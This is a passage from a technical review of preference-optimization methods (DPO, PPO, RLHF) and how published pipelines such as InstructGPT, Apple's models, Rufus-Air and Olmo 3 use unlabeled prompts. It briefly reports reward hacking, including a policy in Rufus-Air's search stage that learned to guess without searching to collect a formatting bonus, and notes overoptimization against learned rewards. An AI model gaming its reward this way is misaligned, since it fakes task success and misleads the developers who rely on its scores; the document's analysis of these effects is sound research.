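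The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 7.6% before any preference training to 15.4%, and the score on MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, rose from 6.38 to 6.94. The method also scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 than DPO trained on all 60,000 UltraFeedback labels, and it outperformed the same loop with labels from PairRM, a published reward model.

The earlier result that a DPO policy can't learn from its own scores assumed a fixed reference policy. It doesn't apply here because Kim and colleagues reset the reference to the latest policy in each round. As in the formula above, each round then pushes the policy further in the direction it already prefers. This can improve the policy if the first round moved it too little, but the new prompts provide no independent check on whether the direction is right.

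Some of Kim and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. The method improved models even without any labeled pairs, so not all of the gain can come from spreading human preferences to new prompts. The ordinary win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by more than 16 points, about twice as much as the length-controlled one, so part of the improvement came from longer answers. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) uses a similar loop but adds a length term when judging responses.

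The comparison with PairRM doesn't show that a reward model is unnecessary either. PairRM was trained on other preference data, so it may have judged responses by different criteria. A fairer comparison would use a reward model trained on the same 2,000 pairs, and Singhal and colleagues ran something closer to that. When the policy acted as its own judge in D2PO, training failed to converge on Unique Nouns and Math and went badly on Word Collector. This setup did best on Contrastive Distillation, the only task whose reward, like the implicit reward, consists of log-probabilities. A separate DPO model trained only on gold labels judged about as well as an ordinary reward model. Keeping the judge separate from the policy therefore seems to matter more than the judge's exact form.

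*DeDPO* (2026) applies self-labeling to image generators when few preference labels are available. It considers two sources of additional labels, the policy's implicit reward and a pretrained vision-language model.

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, use a different kind of unlabeled data, prompts that already have one response, such as those in a supervised fine-tuning dataset. They score each response by its average log-probability per token under the current policy. A response that scores above a threshold $\delta$ counts as the winner against an imaginary response that scores exactly $\delta$, and one that scores below $\delta$ counts as the loser. They choose the $\delta$ that best separates the winning and losing responses in the labeled pairs. Training starts with only the labeled pairs and gradually gives the unlabeled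 data more weight. They report that Mistral 7B with 1% of UltraFeedback, around 600 pairs, consistently beat strong baselines with 10%.

The theoretical support for the threshold is weaker than it looks. The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, some threshold separates all the winners from all the losers, provided the average scores of the two groups are far enough apart. With 600 pairs, a 95% guarantee and the same spread $\sigma$ in both groups, the averages must differ by about $9\sigma$. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the averages differ by only about $1\sigma$ for a judge that ranks 75% of pairs correctly, and the best threshold would mislabel about a third of the responses.

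A single threshold also compares scores across prompts, while preference labels only compare responses to the same prompt. The answer "Cyril Ramaphosa" can have a high average log-probability because few other answers are plausible, while a good poem can have a low one because many other poems would also fit the prompt. So some of the pseudo-labels will reflect the type of prompt more than the quality of the response. Lee and colleagues may still get better models, since the labeled pairs keep correcting the policy, but their main result doesn't show that the pseudo-labels are accurate.

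### One optimizer for online and offline training

Comparisons between DPO and PPO usually change the data and the algorithm at once. Swamy and colleagues avoid this by using DPO for both their offline and online policies. They train open Pythia language models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. The offline policy trains on 92,900 human comparisons. For the online policy, a reward model fitted to the same comparisons ranks 25 responses to each prompt, and the policy trains on the best and the worst. All other settings, including the number of training steps, are the same. GPT-4o then compares summaries of 600 test posts.

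Online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's, and the gap stayed about the same when Swamy and colleagues reduced the number of labels. In another test, a round of online DPO improved a policy already trained with offline DPO more than a second pass over the human labels did. Part of this improvement could come from resetting the reference policy, which weakens the penalty. But online training also did better on a measure that combines the fit to the human labels with the penalty, so a weaker penalty is unlikely to explain all of it.

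None of these gains involved unlabeled prompts, because the policy trained only on prompts from the preference dataset. Swamy and colleagues then examined six explanations:

| Proposed source of the advantage | Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh responses are valuable in themselves | The reward model learned from the old pairs, so its labels add no information about preferences | Insufficient on its own |
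| Offline DPO does a worse job of staying near the reference | The gap persists when both methods use the same penalty | A partial cause at most |
| Online training is an easier optimization problem | Both methods use the same optimizer, and many more prompts barely help | Not supported |
| Reward models can learn from a wider range of data | Online DPO still helps when all models train on a narrow dataset | Not supported |
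| Reward models generalize better to unfamiliar responses | They do, but they are also more accurate on familiar ones | True, but the cause is unclear |
| Simple rewards narrow the search for a policy | The advantage disappears on tasks where the reward is no simpler than the policy | Best supported |

Only the test of easier optimization added prompts. Swamy and colleagues sampled responses to the posts in their supervised fine-tuning dataset, labeled them with the reward model, and added them to the training set, which barely changed the win rate. They describe this as nearly tripling the data, but the sizes they list, 92,900 comparisons and 117,000 posts, give a factor of about 2.3.

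This is good evidence that more prompts of the same kind add little once there are many. The prompts all came from Reddit, so the reward model was scoring familiar kinds of posts, and it had plenty of labels. If the prompt-sampling error falls as $1/\sqrt m$, the added posts would reduce it by about a third, but with 92,900 prompts it may already have been tiny. The test also couldn't detect a small gain, because with 600 test posts the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 2 points. Swamy and colleagues didn't try adding the same posts when labels were scarce, or adding prompts of a new kind, which are the cases where unlabeled prompts should help most.

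The hypothesis that reward models can learn from a wider range of data is separate from the case for unlabeled prompts, and either could be true without the other. The hypothesis concerns the first stage of training, where a reward model may benefit more than a policy does from varied labeled comparisons, which people or another judge must still provide. The case for unlabeled prompts concerns the second stage, when the reward model is finished and the policy trains on more prompts.

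To test the first-stage hypothesis, Swamy and colleagues built a narrow dataset. For each prompt in the preference dataset, they sampled two responses from the supervised fine-tuned model and had GPT-4o pick the better one. They then trained the reward model and the offline policy on these pairs. Online DPO starting from the fine-tuned model now only matched offline DPO. Starting from the offline DPO policy, it still gave an improvement, which would be unexpected if online DPO needed wide data to help. The experiment narrowed the range of responses but kept the same prompts, so it doesn't test whether reward models make better use of varied prompts or whether policies need them.

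A third option is to use unlabeled prompts to train the reward model. *West-of-N* (2024) trains a base reward model on labeled pairs, uses it to label the policy's responses to new prompts, and trains a second reward model on both sets of data. Reinforcement learning then uses the second model. The new prompts affect the reward error as well as the prompt-sampling error, and they could increase the reward error if the base model's labels are poor.

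Swamy and colleagues tested the explanation they favor on two tasks where a reward model should have no advantage. The first was to write two-word summaries, with at most 5 tokens instead of 53. Online DPO improved the win rate by at most about 1 point. The second kept the longer summaries but replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with one written by a person. Online DPO did not improve the score, although another pass of offline DPO improved it slightly.

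Both results agree with the prediction, but other explanations remain possible. Two-word summaries leave little room for improvement. For ROUGE-L, a reward model would have to infer the human summary of each post, which it can't do from the post alone. Its scores would be poor, and online DPO would fail for that reason. More generally, if the reward depends on facts that differ from prompt to prompt and that the reward model can't infer, using it to label unlabeled prompts won't help, however many there are.

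Swamy and colleagues also found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy, and that making it larger than the policy didn't help. So at least for summaries, scoring extra prompts may take little compute compared with generating the responses.

### Reward model, sampling or reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning looks like the least important of the three. The gap of 10 to 12 points in Swamy and colleagues' experiments appeared without any. Singhal and colleagues compared the algorithms directly, with the same 50,000 gold labels for each. These are the final rewards, where higher is better:

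| Method | Unique Nouns | Word Collector | Contrastive Distillation | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on gold labels | 12.0 | 6.9 | 0.08 | −17.1 |
| PPO with a fixed reward model | 24.9 | 6.7 | −0.20 | −13.2 |
| DPO with a fixed reward model | 33.2 | 7.8 | 0.22 | −3.5 |

DPO with a reward model did best on every task, while PPO beat ordinary DPO on only two of the four. PPO is harder to tune, and Singhal and colleagues found it less stable, so its scores may understate how well it can perform. Still, the results show that a policy can benefit from a reward model without PPO.

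*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* proves a theoretical exception. When the policy class is too weak, online DPO can do worse than RLHF even if its labels follow the true preferences and it samples responses in a way designed to imitate the RLHF objective. The proof also holds with a learned reward in place of the true one. The mix of prompts also matters most when the policy class is too weak, so PPO might use unlabeled prompts somewhat better than DPO does. The paper also shows that online DPO can beat RLHF when the reward and policy classes match and are both too weak, but this requires true preferences on the new responses, which a reward model can't supply.

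The effect of the reward model is harder to separate from that of on-policy sampling, because each depends on the other. New responses are useless without labels, and the self-labeling runs in D2PO show that the policy can label them poorly. A reward model adds little if it only relabels the kind of responses that already have labels, as in Swamy and colleagues' narrow dataset. The improvement came when the reward model scored responses from a policy that had changed during training. D2PO's results suggest that this has a limit, because a fixed reward model eventually loses accuracy on such responses and needs new labels.

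Any method with a separate judge can use unlabeled prompts, and two-stage RLHF is only one such method. Li, Xu and Yu compared DPO with policies trained against a reward model, but never trained DPO on the reward model's labels. Doing so might have closed much of the gap between DPO and those policies in their neural bandit. The comparisons in this section suggest that most of the practical gain comes from judging new responses, whether or not the prompts are new, at least when the labeled prompts are numerous and similar to the test prompts.

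## How published training pipelines use unlabeled prompts

Developers who publish their training recipes usually report which prompts they used in the policy step, and some explain why. These reports are weaker evidence than controlled experiments, because developers preparing a model for release seldom repeat a run just to change the prompts. But the reports show how much developers rely on extra prompts and which ones they leave out.

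### InstructGPT and the supply of unlabeled prompts

Ouyang and colleagues took most of InstructGPT's prompts from the Playground, a web page where OpenAI's customers could try early versions of the model. They removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and kept at most 200 per customer. Labelers wrote 6,623 of the 33,207 labeled prompts for the reward model, and customers wrote the rest. The 31,144 unlabeled prompts for PPO all came from customers.

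As noted in the first section, InstructGPT is a counterexample to the common claim that unlabeled prompts outnumber labeled pairs. Labelers ranked four to nine responses to each labeled prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt and at least 199,000 in total. Many of these pairs are redundant, since ranking A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. Counting only adjacent responses in each ranking still leaves at least 99,600 comparisons, over three times the number of unlabeled prompts.

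PPO generated about 256,000 responses, roughly eight per prompt, so the policy step relied on repeated sampling as well as new prompts. The new prompts may have helped mainly by changing the mix of prompt sources. Labelers wrote a fifth of the reward-model prompts, while the PPO prompts, like those in the main evaluation, all came from customers. Ouyang and colleagues don't say whether the reward-model and PPO training sets share any prompts.

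Two other early pipelines made less use of new prompts. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduces OpenAI's 2020 work on summarizing Reddit posts. The original PPO run lasted a million episodes (one response to one prompt each), but the supervised fine-tuning set has only 116,722 posts, so the paper infers that PPO went through the set about 8.6 times. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers trained the policy on the prompts from their labeled pairs, with the responses removed.

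| Pipeline | Labeled data for the reward model | Policy-training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization (2020) | 92,900 pairs | 116,722 posts, reused |
| InstructGPT (2022) | 33,207 prompts, at least 199,000 pairs | 31,144 separate prompts |
| Anthropic's assistant (2022) | Human comparisons | The same prompts, without the responses |

Only the summarization work had more policy prompts than labeled pairs, by a factor of about 1.3.

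Later prompt sets were much larger. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes PPO training on 1.25 million prompts, each with a reference response, in a set built without human annotators. The prompts come mostly from public datasets such as UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with a smaller share from real users of chat platforms, and none overlap with the fine-tuning prompts. Most runs took about 48 hours on 32 GPUs, which comes to less than \$8,000 at an assumed \$5 per GPU-hour. One human-labeled pair per prompt would cost about \$1.6 million at Banerjee and colleagues' \$1.30 per pair. Developers can therefore afford this many prompts, but they may not need them, since Hou and colleagues found that most of the improvement came early in training.

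### Apple's filter for prompts that people agree on

Apple (2025) describes two models behind its Apple Intelligence features, a small one that runs on devices and a larger one that runs on servers. After supervised fine-tuning, both go through reinforcement learning on four kinds of prompt:

| Prompts | Source of the reward |
|---|---|
| Text, including many languages | Reward model |
| Images with text | Reward model |
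| Math | A rule that checks the answer |
| Science and math questions with images | A rule that checks the answer |

Apple doesn't report how many prompts each category has, but it explains how it chose the text prompts. In a random sample of its preference data, human graders disagreed on about 20–30% of comparisons. The prompts in those cases were usually subjective, difficult or obscure, and graders also struggled to judge how helpful the responses were overall.

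Apple therefore trained a second reward model that it used only to select prompts. This model has extra outputs for what Apple calls cohesion, or whether different judgments of the same responses are consistent. One kind of cohesion measures whether the preference label agrees with the ranking implied by the predicted helpfulness scores. The other measures whether the helpfulness labels agree with the helpfulness implied by the predicted reward. The algorithm then searches among prompts with similar meanings and keeps those with the highest cohesion. This should preserve some variety, since keeping the most cohesive prompts overall could discard whole topics.

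Replacing Apple's previous text-only prompt set with the new one improved results by 4% on Arena Hard, a chat benchmark, and by 7% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Overall satisfaction among human graders rose by 1.3–2.0%, depending on the region. These gains suggest that the choice of prompts matters, but Apple doesn't say whether the two sets also differ in size or source, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from the cohesion filter.

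Leaving out ambiguous prompts also has a downside, because users still ask subjective questions and the policy answers them using what it learned from other prompts. In the two-prompt example from the theory, including a prompt could help even when the reward model was wrong about it, as long as the behavior carried over from the other prompt was worse. Apple's filter makes sense if the reward model's errors on ambiguous prompts do more harm than the carried-over behavior.

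### Rufus-Air's last stage

In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) are more open about the prompts that failed. Their pipeline at Amazon starts from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, it runs seven stages of reinforcement learning: reasoning, coding, instruction following, three kinds of tool use, and finally RLHF. Only the RLHF stage uses a learned reward model, the open Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B.

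For that stage, they considered the prompts from three public preference datasets. They first dropped examples with empty or broken responses, then scored the remaining pairs with the reward model.

| Dataset | Examples | After filtering | Average score, preferred | Average score, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 84,402 | 53,502 | 17.06 | 12.08 |
| HelpSteer3 | 38,459 | 29,506 | 9.60 | 2.95 |
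| HH-RLHF | 112,052 | 75,815 | −4.23 | −8.41 |

A clear separation between a dataset's existing responses was a poor guide to how the reward model would perform on the policy's own responses. HelpSteer3 has the widest gap between preferred and rejected responses, but during policy training the reward model scored HelpSteer3's more complex instructions inconsistently. The reward rose slowly, while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.

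Prompts about instruction following and tool use were also unsuitable, because the reward model couldn't reliably tell whether a response met complex constraints. The pipeline trains those skills in earlier stages, with other rewards. Training on the unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts noticeably damaged coding and instruction following. Chang and colleagues chose the 75,815 HH-RLHF prompts that passed the filter, but don't explain why they didn't use the Arena prompts.

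HH-RLHF comes with human preference labels, but the RLHF stage does not use them. At \$1.30 each, those labels would have cost about \$99,000. The developers could have trained on them with DPO without buying any labels. They chose reinforcement learning to apply the reward to the policy's own responses, not to save money on labels. The reward model may already have been trained on these prompts, since HH-RLHF is a popular source of preference data.

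The released model may also have been trained on only about a tenth of the prompts. It comes from iteration 29 of the run, which would have covered about 7,400 prompts if the RLHF stage used 256 per iteration, as the reasoning and instruction-following stages did.

Chang and colleagues took two precautions against overoptimization, which they call reward hacking. They put RLHF last, because a learned reward is the easiest to exploit and this order limits how long the policy trains against it. They note that the order doesn't protect gains from earlier stages, since every stage updates the same parameters. They also added a length penalty, because responses had grown longer in earlier stages without becoming more useful.

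The length penalty lowers an overlong response's score only if the reward model gave it a positive score. This threshold is arbitrary because only the gaps between scores matter, and Chang and colleagues warn against comparing scores across datasets. On HH-RLHF prompts, where even the preferred responses average −4.23, the penalty may not apply to some overlong responses.

On Arena-Hard v2, an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. The RLHF stage raised the win rate from 83.1% to 89.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on its creative-writing prompts, though the official GLM-4.5-Air release scores 60.3% on the latter. Scores on the other benchmarks that Chang and colleagues monitored changed by at most 1.3 points. They also tracked the learned reward on Arena-Hard prompts during training, and if that influenced which checkpoint they released,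 the gains are somewhat overstated.

Apple and Amazon both chose prompts based on how well they could judge the answers. ByteDance's filter, which kept only the lowest-scoring tenth of its new prompts, may have worked for the same reason. Developers probably don't see extra prompts as an unqualified benefit, since they throw so many away.

### DPO on 200,000 prompts without a reward model

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, trained with DPO and then reinforcement learning. For the version that writes out its reasoning, the DPO stage uses 200,000 prompts from sources such as WildChat and UltraFeedback. A strong model, Qwen3 32B, writes the preferred response to each prompt, and a much weaker 0.6-billion-parameter model from the same family writes the rejected one. Neither a person nor a reward model compares the responses.

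DPO can also use unlabeled prompts by treating a strong model's answer as preferred over a weak model's. This works as long as the strong model usually gives the better answer, which is a safe assumption when it is over fifty times larger than the weak one. The policy learns what separates the two models, so the labels contain no information about human preferences that both models satisfy equally well.

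Further supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, which contained Qwen3 32B's reasoning, made the model worse, while contrasting that reasoning with the weaker model's made it better on most tests. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's score rose from 66.2 to 70.7 on the 2025 AIME math competition and from 69.1 to 78.6 on AlpacaEval 2, but fell from 83.9 to 80.6 on IFEval, which tests instruction following. Although labels were almost free, the developers tuned the number of pairs instead of using as many prompts as possible, since stopping DPO early turned out to be important.

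### Programs that check the answers

In the reinforcement learning stage of *Olmo 3*, programs judge most of the responses. The reasoning version (Think) and the version that answers directly (Instruct) use different mixes:

| Type of prompt | Think | Instruct | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 30,186 | 38,000 | Functions that test each constraint |
| Math | 30,186 | 64,000 | Comparison with a known answer |
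| Coding | 23,110 | 20,000 | Test cases |
| General chat | 21,387 | 49,950 | A language model as judge |

Programs check the responses to about 80% of the Think prompts and 71% of the Instruct prompts. Many general chat prompts also come with a reference answer for the judge to use. Only the WildChat prompts, which make up 7% of the Think set and 11% of the Instruct set, seem to have neither a reference answer nor a label. The judge is Qwen3 32B, an ordinary language model that the developers didn't train on human comparisons for this purpose, so this stage isn't two-stage RLHF.

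Checking answers with a program reduces the number of prompts that need a learned reward. A program can check whether an answer to the South African question contains "Ramaphosa", and can do so equally well for a million similar questions, but it can't check whether the polite caveat was helpful. The case for scoring unlabeled prompts with a reward model now applies mainly to conversation, writing, tone and safety. In math and coding, extra prompts can still help, but the signal comes from the answer or test cases attached to each prompt. DPO can use that signal too, by pairing a response that passes the check with one that fails.

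These checks also have errors. For several coding datasets, *Olmo 3* used models to write both the solutions and the test cases. The pipeline kept a problem if the solution passed more than 80% of the tests, then deleted the tests it failed, so a faulty solution could remain with only the tests it passed. Hand-written rewards can also encourage cheating. In Rufus-Air's search stage, a small bonus for putting the final answer in a box taught the policy to guess without searching, so the developers removed the bonus.

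The *Olmo 3* results show that prompts with checkable answers can remain useful through long training. The developers first trained the 32-billion-parameter Think model for 750 steps, then continued to 2,300 steps on the same prompts. The AIME 2025 score rose from 72.5 to 78.1, and the score on IFBench, a harder instruction-following test, rose from 47.6 to 68.1. The AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 74.2 to 69.1, the same as before DPO. Chat prompts, which had a less reliable reward, were a minority of the training set, so the decline could come from the mix of prompts as much as from the judge.

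### Missing comparisons

None of these reports compares a pipeline with and without its extra prompts. Ouyang and colleagues report no PPO run on the reward model's prompts alone. Apple compared two prompt sets, and Chang and colleagues compared the model before and after the whole RLHF stage, but in both comparisons several things changed at once. Chang and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their conclusions come from training experience rather than full ablations, which remove one component at a time.

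Rufus-Air would suit the missing comparison because its last stage is short and its data are public. One run could apply DPO to the human labels of the same 75,815 HH-RLHF pairs, and another could apply it to pairs that the Skywork model picks from the policy's own responses. A third run could repeat the existing stage on a tenth of the prompts to test whether the rest contributed anything.
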